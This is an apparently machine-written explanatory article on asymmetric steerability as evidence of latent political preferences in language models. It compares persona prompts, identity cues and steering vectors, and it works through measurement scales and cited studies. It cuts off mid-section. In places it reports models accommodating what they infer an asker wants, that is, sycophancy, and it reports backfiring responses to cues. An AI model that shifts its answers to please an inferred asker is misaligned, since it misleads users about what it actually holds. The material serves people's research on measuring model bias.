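# Asymmetric steerability as evidence of latent political preferences in language models

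## What would it mean for a language model to have a latent political preference?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, which yields a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage known as instruction tuning. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that have gone through both stages. People ask them about abortion, taxes and immigration, and since at least 2022 researchers have also asked them political questions to find out whether they favour one side.

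Steerability is how far a model's answers change when a prompt, or an intervention in the model's internal workings, pushes them in a stated direction. Many models move further when researchers push them to the right than to the left. This difference in response to opposite pushes of supposedly equal strength is called asymmetric steerability. One possible explanation is a latent political preference, an unobserved, stable disposition toward one political side that would help cause the model's answers across many contexts. Other explanations predict much the same movement, and some of them point to the opposite political side.

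### How audits place a model on a left-right scale

Most audits use a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, score these answers 2, 1, −1 and −2, flip the sign where agreement is the left-wing answer, and average the results, so a negative score is left-wing.

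Agreement can mislead, because a model may agree with anything. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, therefore also wrote a politically reversed version of each statement, and scored left-wing and right-wing statements separately:

Bias(side) = share of answers that agree − share of answers that disagree

Total = (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement from both sides scores zero. Faulborn and colleagues would not call it biased, because they follow political science in requiring an ideology to be coherent.

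Other audits compare models with people. Törnberg and Schimmel compared models' answers to 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models answer as voters, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices, and placed them on the same scales as their human counterparts.

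A model's baseline answers, the ones it gives when nobody tries to steer it, usually fall left of centre. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that leading models' answers were closer to the views of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and all six leaned left on three questionnaires. A month later Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, found six of seven commercial models in the left-progressive quarter of the political compass. The exception, Grok-4.3, was progressive on social questions and slightly right of centre on economic ones. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a left lean in every model it put through a German voting-advice questionnaire, and Peng, Yang and Lee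 (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, place most of their 43 models on the left or centre-left. The finding covers several generations of models, but developers have since replaced many of them, and it may not hold for the newest.

It is harder to say how far left the models lean. Every model that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with American voters fell on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. When compared with members of Congress on the main partisan dimension, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass exaggerates the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

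The lean seems to arise mainly during instruction tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same survey to the base and tuned versions of three models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The base versions' answers mostly fell near the political centre, and the tuned versions' answers fell near those of the average strong Democrat. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this shift was inevitable because training for harmlessness and honesty rewards harm avoidance, fairness and respect for scientific consensus, which the left also prizes. The argument rests on broad and contestable generalisations about left-wing and right-wing people and governments. Even if it is right, it explains where the default answers come from but doesn't establish whether anything stable lies behind them.

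### Four ways to push a model

A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as someone with given political views. Bućan and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets before a conversation begins. They wrote each persona in 70 to 250 words, addressing the model as "you" and describing a character such as a hardline social authoritarian or a revolutionary economic leftist.

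An identity cue is much lighter because it states who is asking without instructing the model to agree. Törnberg and Schimmel opened their questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," or with the same sentence naming a progressive Democrat instead.

A researcher can use opposed requests for help to test for a political preference without asking the model for its opinion. The researcher requests the same piece of work for each side, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them, and compares how willingly and how well the model does each. Bućan and colleagues point to a paired evaluation of this kind by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

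The fourth push acts on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results as it processes text. Researchers can add another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations to change the output while keeping the prompt the same. Kim, Evans and Schein reported in 2025 that models represent political ideology along roughly straight directions in the space of activations, which Bućan and colleagues liken to a tunable dial.

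Bućan and colleagues and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that personas moved models further toward the authoritarian right than toward the libertarian left. Törnberg and Schimmel used identity cues and found a rightward shift about eight times as large as the leftward one. These tests differ because a persona prompt tells the model to play a role, while an identity cue can lead it to give answers the user would like. A preference that helps cause answers across contexts should be detectable with more than one kind of prompt.

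### Three things that go by the name of preference

In the weakest sense, a preference is a default answer. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" this way, to mean a regular pattern in the positions a model expresses, and make no claim about beliefs. They add that a model has a family of response patterns that vary with role and instructions, rather than a single latent ideology. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that its larger tuned models fell on the libertarian left when given no persona, but does not treat this as proof that every model has a stable ideological preference.

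A stronger sense of "preference" requires a disposition that holds across contexts. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026, *AI Revealed Preferences*) looked for such dispositions outside politics by making 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that wanting something is just being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

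A default answer need not reflect such a disposition. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote, and they came out left of the parliamentary centre. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked them to vote, and most of them sided most closely with the centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction in the referenda (rank correlation −0.25). That correlation covers only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate link, and the referenda allowed only yes or no where Smartvote offers four grades. Still, the left lean did not carry over from principles to concrete proposals. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large consistently voted no, on 94% and 83% of the referenda, at similar rates whether a yes was the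 progressive or the conservative vote, so if they were expressing a preference, it was for the status quo.

In the third sense, a latent preference is an internal state that causes the model's choices. Economists have long disagreed about whether preferences are such states. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourists, who treat a preference as only a redescription of what people do, and mentalists, who treat it as a real mental state. They side with the mentalists. In language models, the mentalist view can be tested by experiment. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, set three tests for a direction in the activations: it must predict what the model chooses, the activation along it must change when the model's evaluation changes, and adding it must alter the choice. They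 found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that passed all three. Steering with it raised the chance that the model chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. But when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher than benign ones along the same direction. So an internal state that causes choices can still depend on the persona the model has been given.

A latent political preference combines the second sense with the third. It has to be stable, and it has to be part of what causes the model's answers. Questionnaires are poorly suited to showing causation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the latent quantities of test theory make sense only if we take them to be real, but that a model of differences between people does not justify causal claims about any one person. By the same reasoning, a scale that neatly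 ranks 43 language models from left to right does not establish that a left-right quantity inside any of them causes its answers.

### Why the latent part has to be inferred

An answer depends on at least four things:

answer = f(latent position, push, item, wording) + chance

An item is one question or statement. The researcher chooses the push, the item and the wording, and observes the answer. Nobody observes the latent position. The simplest version of f adds the parts together on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other, which has no floor or ceiling:

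log-odds of the right-wing answer = θ + s − b + c

Here θ is the latent position, with higher values further right, and s is the shift that the push produces. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on the scale at which its right-wing answer becomes as likely as not. The effect of wording and answer format is c. (Item response theory, the standard statistical treatment, also lets some items separate respondents more sharply than others.)

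The baseline does not determine θ, because raising θ and every b by one unit leaves all the answers unchanged. A left-wing score can therefore come from a left-wing model or from a questionnaire whose right-wing statements are hard for anyone to endorse. The term c may also include a habit of the model, such as agreeing with whatever it reads. On a personality questionnaire, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that differences between models reflected such habits more than differences in the trait. Finally, s may not be zero even when the researcher adds no push. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a bare survey question already suggests a certain kind of asker and the model adapts to that asker, so the usual audit score mixes the model's disposition, this adaptation, and the political make-up of the questions.

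Subtracting the baseline answer from the steered one removes b and c, but it also removes θ, leaving only the change in s. In this simple version, unequal movement shows that the two pushes had unequal effects, but not where the model stands. It is informative about θ only if a push works differently on models in different positions, or if the researcher measures movement on a bounded scale, such as a percentage, where the starting point limits how far an answer can move.

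### The rival readings and what each predicts

If a model gives left-leaning answers by default but can be steered much further right than left, it might have an underlying conservative disposition that tuning has hidden and steering reveals. The base models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested are weak evidence against this explanation. They sat mostly near the centre, but they did so because their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative ones, which a model with no political disposition would also produce.

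A left-leaning model could show the same movement because it has more room to move right. If a model gives the right-wing answer 12% of the time, the log-odds of that answer are −2. A push of 2 units to the right raises the rate to 50%, a gain of 38 points, while an equal push to the left lowers it to 2%, a loss of 10 points. Measured in percentage points, the model looks almost four times as steerable to the right, even though the pushes are equal. Bućan and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for their own results.

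A model may give conservative answers without preferring any side. It may be following an instruction to play a conservative, or it may be shifting toward what a conservative asker presumably wants to hear, which is called accommodation or sycophancy.

Either a left-wing preference or a bad prompt would explain why a model's answers hardly change when it is prompted to move right. Hagendorff cites work in which prompts meant to draw out conservative views often produced left-leaning answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports the reverse in some smaller models, which moved right on economic questions when given left-libertarian personas. Every model with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) moved as intended. Because the failure disappears in larger models, it looks more like trouble understanding the persona than a right-wing preference.

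A left-wing preference could make a model easier to push right than left, because it starts further left and has more room to move, or harder to push right, because the preference counteracts the push. The direction of the asymmetry alone therefore can't show which way a model leans, but the two explanations make different predictions about other measurements.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
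|---|---|---|
| Hidden right-wing preference | The extra rightward movement survives on the log-odds scale and appears under several kinds of push | The extra movement vanishes once the analysis allows for the starting point |
| Left-wing preference with more room | Models that start further left move further right and less far left; a model that starts on the right shows the reverse | A large asymmetry in models that start at the centre |
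| Left-wing preference that resists | Models that start further left move less to the right, however the researcher words the push | The most left-leaning models move right most easily |
| Obedience to instructions | Equal instructions have equal effects in both directions, and stronger ones move the model further | Large shifts after a cue that contains no instruction |
| Accommodation | Answers follow what the model takes the asker to want, including the asker implied by a bare question | Changing the asker's identity makes no difference |
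| A faulty push | Rewording the prompt or rebuilding the steering vector changes or removes the asymmetry | The asymmetry persists across many independent versions |

Some of these predictions overlap. Törnberg and Schimmel treat a larger rightward shift in the most left-leaning models as a sign of accommodation, but they note that a ceiling on the scale predicts the same pattern. The pattern is evidence against resistance, but it does little to distinguish accommodation from differences in how much room models have to move on the scale. Bućan and colleagues reason that a model which only mirrors its instructions should move further with every stronger prompt. If the model stops moving, that is evidence against pure mirroring, although the model may have reached the end of the questionnaire's scale.

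Models that start at the centre make a cleaner test, since they have equal room to move in both directions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, ran such a test outside politics. They gave five model families forced choices, such as which of two groups to save from death, and added matched cues toward one option or the other. On two of their three benchmarks, about 40% of the cases with a neutral baseline still moved significantly more in one direction; on the third, 9% did. They call this "latent directional sensitivity", and lack of room cannot easily explain it. Asymmetry can evidently carry information that default answers lack, but it is less clear what it reveals about preference, because the easier direction did not always match the models' default lean. The models were easier to push further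 along that lean on the life-saving dilemmas, but easier to push away from it on a benchmark of social stereotypes.

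## How is a difference in steerability measured?

Researchers measure steerability in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide which side a model seems easier to push toward. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to a two-option question 80% of the time. A prompt favouring the left raises that to 90%, and a mirror-image prompt favouring the right lowers it to 64%. The right-wing prompt moves the model 16 percentage points and the left-wing prompt only 10, so the model seems easier to push right. But both prompts change the log-odds by the same amount, 0.81, so on that measure the model is equally easy to push either way.

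### Distance moved and distance remaining

The simplest measure is the percentage-point shift:

shift toward a side = share of answers for that side with the push − share without it

Political studies often report this kind of difference in percentages or in points on an opinion scale. For example, in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wordings in favour of a position moved nine models 0.74 points from their baseline on average, while wordings against it moved them only 0.23 points. The study's design could not show whether the models' starting positions explained the gap.

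Displacement applies the same idea to a whole questionnaire:

displacement = distance from the baseline position to the steered position

Bućan and colleagues measure displacement as the straight-line distance a model's answers move on a map with an economic and a social axis. This distance doesn't record direction, so an economic persona that changed only a model's social answers would still produce some displacement. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call such unrequested changes side effects and measure them separately. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it tended to make the text more formal as well.

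Proximity starts from the other end:

proximity = distance from the steered position to the target

A smaller number means the model ended up closer to the target. If the targets in the example are 100% and 0% left-wing answers, the model ends 10 points from the target after the leftward push and 64 points from it after the rightward push. The leftward push therefore brought the model nearer to its target, even though the rightward push moved it further. Bućan and colleagues found the same disagreement between the two measures on economic questions. Neither measure accounts for the starting point. A model that begins on the left will tend to show more displacement to the right and better proximity on the left, even if it responds equally to both pushes.

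One remedy is to divide the model's shift by the distance it was supposed to move. Chang and colleagues similarly scale errors in the requested direction, dividing the remaining gap by the size of the requested change. Here the leftward push covers 10 of a possible 20 points and the rightward push 16 of a possible 80, so by this measure the model is two and a half times as steerable to the left.

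### An early steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, gave an early formal definition that was meant to take the baseline into account. They tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, including "politically liberal" and "politically conservative". To steer a model, they told it that it abides by certain principles and listed one or more statements typical of the trait or of its opposite. They then asked whether it would say various other statements about the same trait, and turned the yes and no answers into a probability distribution for how strongly the model shows it. The index for the positive direction, toward more of the trait, is

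index(+) = [W(base, max+) − W(steered, max+)] / W(max+, max−)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. "Base" is the distribution without steering, and max+ and max− are the distributions the model would have if all its answers fell on the positive or the negative side. The numerator is how much closer steering brought the model to the extreme. The index for the negative direction has the same form, with max− as the target.

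Miehling and colleagues point out that a model may fail to move either because its baseline leaves little room or because it resists steering despite having room. They call this room, W(base, max+), the steering capacity. The index does not distinguish these cases because it divides by the full width of the scale rather than by the capacity. With extremes at 0% and 100%, the model in the example scores 0.10 to the left and 0.16 to the right, which are its shifts of 10 and 16 percentage points written as fractions.

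Their political results show why this matters. Before any steering, Llama 3 8B scored 0.99 on "politically liberal", so no prompt could make it measurably more liberal. It scored 0.58 on "politically conservative". A single steering statement moved it 0.17 in the positive direction and 0.50 in the negative direction, averaged over the political traits. If those two traits make up the political group, the model had about 0.2 of the scale to move up and almost 0.8 to move down. The positive push then used roughly four fifths of its room and the negative push less than two thirds, which reverses the ranking. (The positive direction is liberal for one trait and conservative for the other, so these figures compare accepting a political label with rejecting it, and say nothing about left against right.)

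### Asymmetry in log-odds

Blandfort and colleagues measure each push by its effect on the log-odds:

s(side) = log-odds of that side's answer with a push toward it − log-odds of the same answer at baseline

Asymmetry is the difference between the two shifts:

Asym(left, right) = s(right) − s(left)

A positive value means the model is easier to push right. In the example, the log-odds of the left-wing answer start at ln(80/20) = 1.39. The leftward push raises them to ln(90/10) = 2.20, and the rightward push lowers them to ln(64/36) = 0.58. Both shifts are 0.81, so the asymmetry is zero.

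| Measure | Push to the left | Push to the right | Easier direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point shift | 10 points | 16 points | Right |
| Proximity | 10 points from target | 64 points from target | Left |
| Share of available distance covered | 50% | 20% | Left |
| Steerability index | 0.10 | 0.16 | Right |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.81 | Neither |

Blandfort and colleagues also use a normalised version, which helps when some models move far more than others:

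normalised asymmetry = (s(right) − s(left)) / (|s(left)| + |s(right)| + 0.01)

It runs from −1 to 1. The 0.01 stops the fraction from becoming unstable when neither push has much effect.

Log-odds have a problem at the ends of the scale. If a model gives the same answer every time, the odds are infinite or zero and the logarithm does not exist. The usual repair adds half an answer to each count:

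odds = (answers for the side + 0.5) / (answers against it + 0.5)

As *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* explains, the extra half also removes the main small-sample bias in estimated log-odds, provided the trials are independent. But when a model's answers are unanimous, the estimate depends on the number of trials. A model that gives the left-wing answer 100 times out of 100 gets log-odds of 5.3, and one that gives it 1,000 times out of 1,000 gets 7.6. If the leftward push in the example had produced unanimous answers, the shift would have been about 3.9 with 100 trials and 6.2 with 1,000. Large asymmetries that involve a rate of 0% or 100% therefore deserve some suspicion.

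There is direct evidence that pushes add up on the log-odds scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as those of a psychopath or a moral nihilist, while adding a steering vector of varying strength. They fitted the formula

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

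where m is the strength of the vector, N is the number of examples, b is the starting point and the other letters are constants. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results held back from the fitting. The term for the vector, a·m, does not depend on b, so the same vector adds the same log-odds wherever the model starts. In percentages, the same pushes trace an S-shaped curve, with small effects near 0% and 100% and large ones in the middle. The pattern held only for moderate steering strengths, some models did not respond clearly to steering at all, and none of the personas was political. Still, it is a better reason for using log-odds than mathematical convenience.

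Researchers who work with steering vectors often use a related measure. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) follows a definition by Tan and colleagues, in which steerability is the slope of a straight line relating the strength of the vector to the log-odds between two answers. The log-odds are the difference between the model's internal scores for those answers. A single line fitted to data from steering in both directions would average out any asymmetry, so each direction needs its own slope.

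Log-odds are only one possible scale, and psychologists have long known that changing the scale can create or remove this kind of difference. *Discourse on measurement* notes that in memory experiments, two influences that add up in memory strength can appear to interact when the results are expressed as the chance of recalling a word. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that some order-preserving change of scale will remove a difference in slope between two lines on a graph, unless the lines cross. Similarly, when both pushes move a model the intended way, some order-preserving scale makes that model's two shifts equal. But if a push moves the model away from the side the push favours, the shift will be in the wrong direction on every order-preserving scale.

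### Matched cues in moral choices

Blandfort and colleagues applied these measures to three sets of choices. In the first, which they call triage, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The second was BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one BBQ question, a grandson and grandmother are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't indicate the answer, and the researchers removed the "unknown" option. The third, DailyDilemmas, contains everyday conflicts, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match.

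There were seven kinds of matched cues, including a user's stated preference, a survey result, hearsay, an appeal to what a helpful assistant would do, and three worked examples. Most were a single sentence, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one of the groups. On DailyDilemmas, the cue named a value, such as courage, instead of a group. The researchers tested models from DeepSeek (V3.2), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), xAI (Grok 4.1 Fast), Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) and Alibaba (Qwen3 235B), nearly all of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

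The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Running the same baseline twice changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance cannot explain the cues' average effects.

Blandfort and colleagues counted a condition's baseline as neutral when the model's uncued choices were statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A condition is one model facing one kind of choice with one kind of cue. Of the neutral conditions, 44.4% were asymmetric in triage and 39.3% on BBQ. Testing so many conditions will produce some false positives, and after a correction for this, the rates were 43.0% and 28.6%. The triage result is stronger evidence because it comes from 135 conditions, while the BBQ result comes from only 28, of which 11 were asymmetric before the correction and 8 after it. On DailyDilemmas, the correction lowered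 the rate from 8.8% to 3.4%, which is weak evidence of asymmetry. The researchers note that an even split means less there, because the two options in a dilemma are not interchangeable in the way two groups of people are.

A test can miss a lean that exists, so they also tried a stricter definition, which required the whole margin of error to lie between 45% and 55%. The uncorrected rates hardly changed, at 43.7% in triage and 36.8% on BBQ.

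Some cues backfired, shifting the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Backfires made up 17.7% of the significant shifts in triage and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. Many of them came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which backfired in about three quarters of its significant shifts in triage and on BBQ, while DeepSeek had almost no backfires. In triage, cues against an option the model already preferred backfired twice as often as cues for it (26.1% against 13.1%).

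The normalised measure does not reliably distinguish a cue that backfires from one that the model ignores. GPT-5.2 chose to save the young over the old 57% of the time. This rose to 90% when the user preferred the young, but also rose to 70% when the user preferred the old. The log-odds shifts are 1.86 toward the young and −0.55 toward the old, which give a normalised asymmetry of almost exactly −1. It would also have been almost −1 if GPT-5.2 had ignored the user's preference for the old, so telling resistance from reversal requires looking at the two shifts separately. The reversal persisted across ten rewordings, so it did not depend on the wording of one sentence.

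The size of a model's default lean was a poor guide to the size of its asymmetry. It explained about 16% of the variation in asymmetry across 1,498 conditions, and between 7% and 12% within each benchmark. Even after Blandfort and colleagues allowed for the model, the kind of choice and the kind of cue, more than half of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that must be noise. They therefore seem to go too far in treating all the variation that the default lean doesn't explain as structure that a baseline test cannot recover.

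The correlation was 0.26 in triage, where models were easier to push along their default lean, but it reversed to −0.37 on BBQ. The paper gives −0.36 for DailyDilemmas in one place and a correlation close to zero in another, so that benchmark is best left out of the argument. Pooling all three gives −0.05, which hides the opposite correlations in triage and BBQ.

BBQ's questions about income and unflattering traits are the clearest case. With no cue, the models attached the trait to the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues toward the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while cues toward the low-income person raised it only to 71%. The shifts are 19 and 3 points, or 0.79 and 0.14 in log-odds calculated from those averages. Since the gap remains so large in log-odds, it cannot be explained by 68% having more room to fall than to rise. The models gave the stereotyped answer by default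 but were easily steered away from it, which fits a trained aversion to stereotypes that the question did not bring out without a cue. A political analogue would be a model that leans left by default but has a disposition toward the right that cues bring out.

### Is a neutral starting point better evidence?

These choices were about demographic groups and everyday morals, not parties or policies. Blandfort and colleagues say that their method tests forced choices under pressure and does not measure a model's values directly. Only the method carries over to politics, especially the idea of looking for asymmetry where the default answers are evenly split.

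Starting from an even split has the advantage that the choice of scale hardly matters. Any scale that treats the two answers alike places 30% and 70% equally far from 50%. If one push takes a model from 50% to 80% and the opposite push takes it only to 35%, the first push had the larger effect in percentages, in log-odds and on every other such scale. From a baseline of 80%, different scales can rank the pushes differently, and an asymmetry is informative only if the log-odds scale really describes how the model responds. The ranking is guaranteed to be the same on every such scale only when the baseline is exactly 50%. In one BBQ condition, DeepSeek started at 47%, and a single sentence took it to 2% or to 95%, depending on the direction of the push. The shift to 2% was smaller in percentage points (45 against 48) but larger in log-odds (3.8 against 3.1).

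The average may also be neutral when individual answers are far from neutral. In triage, models without reasoning chose to save the larger group in 82% of cases, and models with reasoning did so in 97%. Each demographic group was the larger one equally often, so a model that only counted lives would split evenly between men and women even if it was decisive on every choice. If the close calls fall mostly on one side, equal pushes can then move the average by unequal amounts because of item difficulty rather than preference.

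The two pushes may not have been equal to begin with, which is a more serious problem. Swapping the names of the groups gives two sentences the same form, but one may be more believable than the other. Averaged over all the cues, Grok 4.1 Fast was about as easy to push toward the rich as toward the poor, yet it followed survey results only when the survey favoured the poor. The model may have a preference for the poor, or it may treat a survey in which people prefer to save the rich as implausible. An even baseline doesn't show which explanation is right.

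Comparing different kinds of cue is more informative, because a stable disposition toward one side should make that side easier to reach whether the cue is a survey, a plea or a set of examples. The results on wealth do not fit this well. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 were easier to push toward the poor with most cues, but worked examples moved both toward the rich, whichever group the examples favoured. At least part of the asymmetry therefore depends on the combination of model and cue, so testing a single kind of cue is not enough to establish a disposition, even when the baseline is neutral.

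Asymmetry is better evidence of a latent preference when the baseline is neutral than when it is skewed, though slanted questions can make a leaning model look neutral. In party politics, few models have neutral overall scores. A researcher could instead select individual questions that a model answers about evenly, using one set of runs to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the shifts. This keeps questions that looked balanced only by luck from distorting the result.

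## Do models move further to the right because they start on the left?

In tests with persona prompts, a left-leaning start seems to account for most of the difference between rightward and leftward movement on economic questions, but a good part remains unexplained on questions of authority and liberty. A model whose default answers lean left is further from a right-wing persona's answers than from a left-wing persona's, so it will usually move further right even if it plays both parts equally well. Comparing each movement with the room available for it shows how much of the asymmetry the starting point doesn't explain.

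### Political labels on 200,000 personas

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of the asymmetry. Four small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B) answered the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 characters, using short descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written personas. The researchers then added "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. The test gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

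With the right-authoritarian label, all four models moved right and toward authority, by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Bernardelle and colleagues concluded that the models moved less toward the left-libertarian corner, but their figures are mixed. Mistral and Zephyr moved further left (2.18 and 1.99 points) than right (1.18 and 1.60 points). The overall pattern came mainly from Llama and Qwen, which barely moved on the economic axis with the left-libertarian label and moved 0.68 and 0.47 points toward authority instead of away from it.

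The same group's larger study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, added three models with at least 70 billion parameters. It used slightly different labels, "right leaning authoritarian" and "left leaning libertarian", and restricted the output to the four permitted answers, so no model could refuse. The table gives the average shifts, with positive numbers for shifts toward the right or toward authoritarianism.

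| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
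| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The three large models moved about three to six times as far with the right-authoritarian label as with the left-libertarian one. The study also reports Cohen's d, which is the shift divided by the spread of scores across personas. For Qwen2.5 72B, d was 4.67 (economic) and 5.71 (social) with the right-authoritarian label, and 1.81 and 2.75 with the left-libertarian label. Social scientists usually call 0.8 large, so all four effects are large. But dividing by the spread does not correct for where a model starts.

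In Llama 3.1 70B, the personas' average distance from their common centre fell from 1.45 points to 0.74 with the left-libertarian label and rose to 2.28 with the right-authoritarian one. Scores bunch together when they approach a limit, so the narrower spread fits the idea that the model had less room to move left. The scores would also bunch together if the model represented left-libertarians as one fixed type and gave every such persona much the same answers.

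Model size seems to affect the shift, but not uniformly. Qwen's rightward economic shift grew from 1.59 points in the 7B version to 5.55 in the 72B version, while Llama's hardly changed between 8B and 70B. On the social axis, the larger versions of both families moved much further toward authority. The first version of the study said that susceptibility to such labels grows with scale. The revised version warns against treating this as a general law, because the large models come from only two families and may also have been trained differently. A small check of GPT-5.1 on 100 personas also found a visibly larger move toward the right-authoritarian corner.

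The small models are the exception. With the left-libertarian label, Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points to the economic right, further than it did with the right-authoritarian label. Mistral and Zephyr also moved right. All three moved the intended way on the social axis, so they may have missed "left leaning" and responded to "libertarian", which in American usage usually means someone who favours free markets. In the 2024 study, which used the same questionnaire and source of personas and nearly the same label, Mistral and Zephyr had moved about two points left. Since such small changes in procedure can reverse the direction of a shift, the small models' results provide little evidence for or against political preferences.

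### Twelve personas and a geometric explanation

Bućan and colleagues argue that the asymmetry is mostly geometric. In May 2026 they tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote personas for four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian), each at three strengths, and added a baseline with no persona. Each model answered 70 items ten times under each of these 13 conditions, for a total of 63,700 answers.

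The questionnaire has a neutral option and gives scores from 0 to 100 on four axes. Three of them matter here: economics (100 is left), society (100 is progressive, 0 traditional) and government (100 is liberty, 0 authority). The researchers measured displacement on the map formed by economics and society, and proximity (where a smaller number is closer) to the persona's end of the relevant axis. The averages for the strongest personas were:

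| Persona | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

All seven models started on the progressive side and all but one on the economic left, so they had further to move to adopt a right-wing or authoritarian persona. Bućan and colleagues conclude that when a study reports only a larger shift to the right, that shift may reflect the models' starting positions rather than a greater readiness to comply with right-wing prompts.

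This argument makes most sense if a persona determines where a model ends up, rather than how far it moves. Someone asked to play a hardline authoritarian gives the answers they think the character would give, rather than adding a fixed amount of authoritarianism to their own opinions. The models seem to do much the same. The choice of persona explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while differences between models explained less than 3% of either. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that were far apart. But the small differences between models suggest that models given the same persona end up in similar places. If the end point is roughly fixed, how far a model moves depends mainly on where it starts.

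This also means the most left-leaning models will tend to move furthest right. The shift is the end position minus the starting position, so the calculation builds in some correlation between start and shift.

### How much of the available room does each persona cover?

If the starting position fully explained the asymmetry, opposite personas should move a model by similar shares of the distance available in each direction. The averages in the table allow a rough check.

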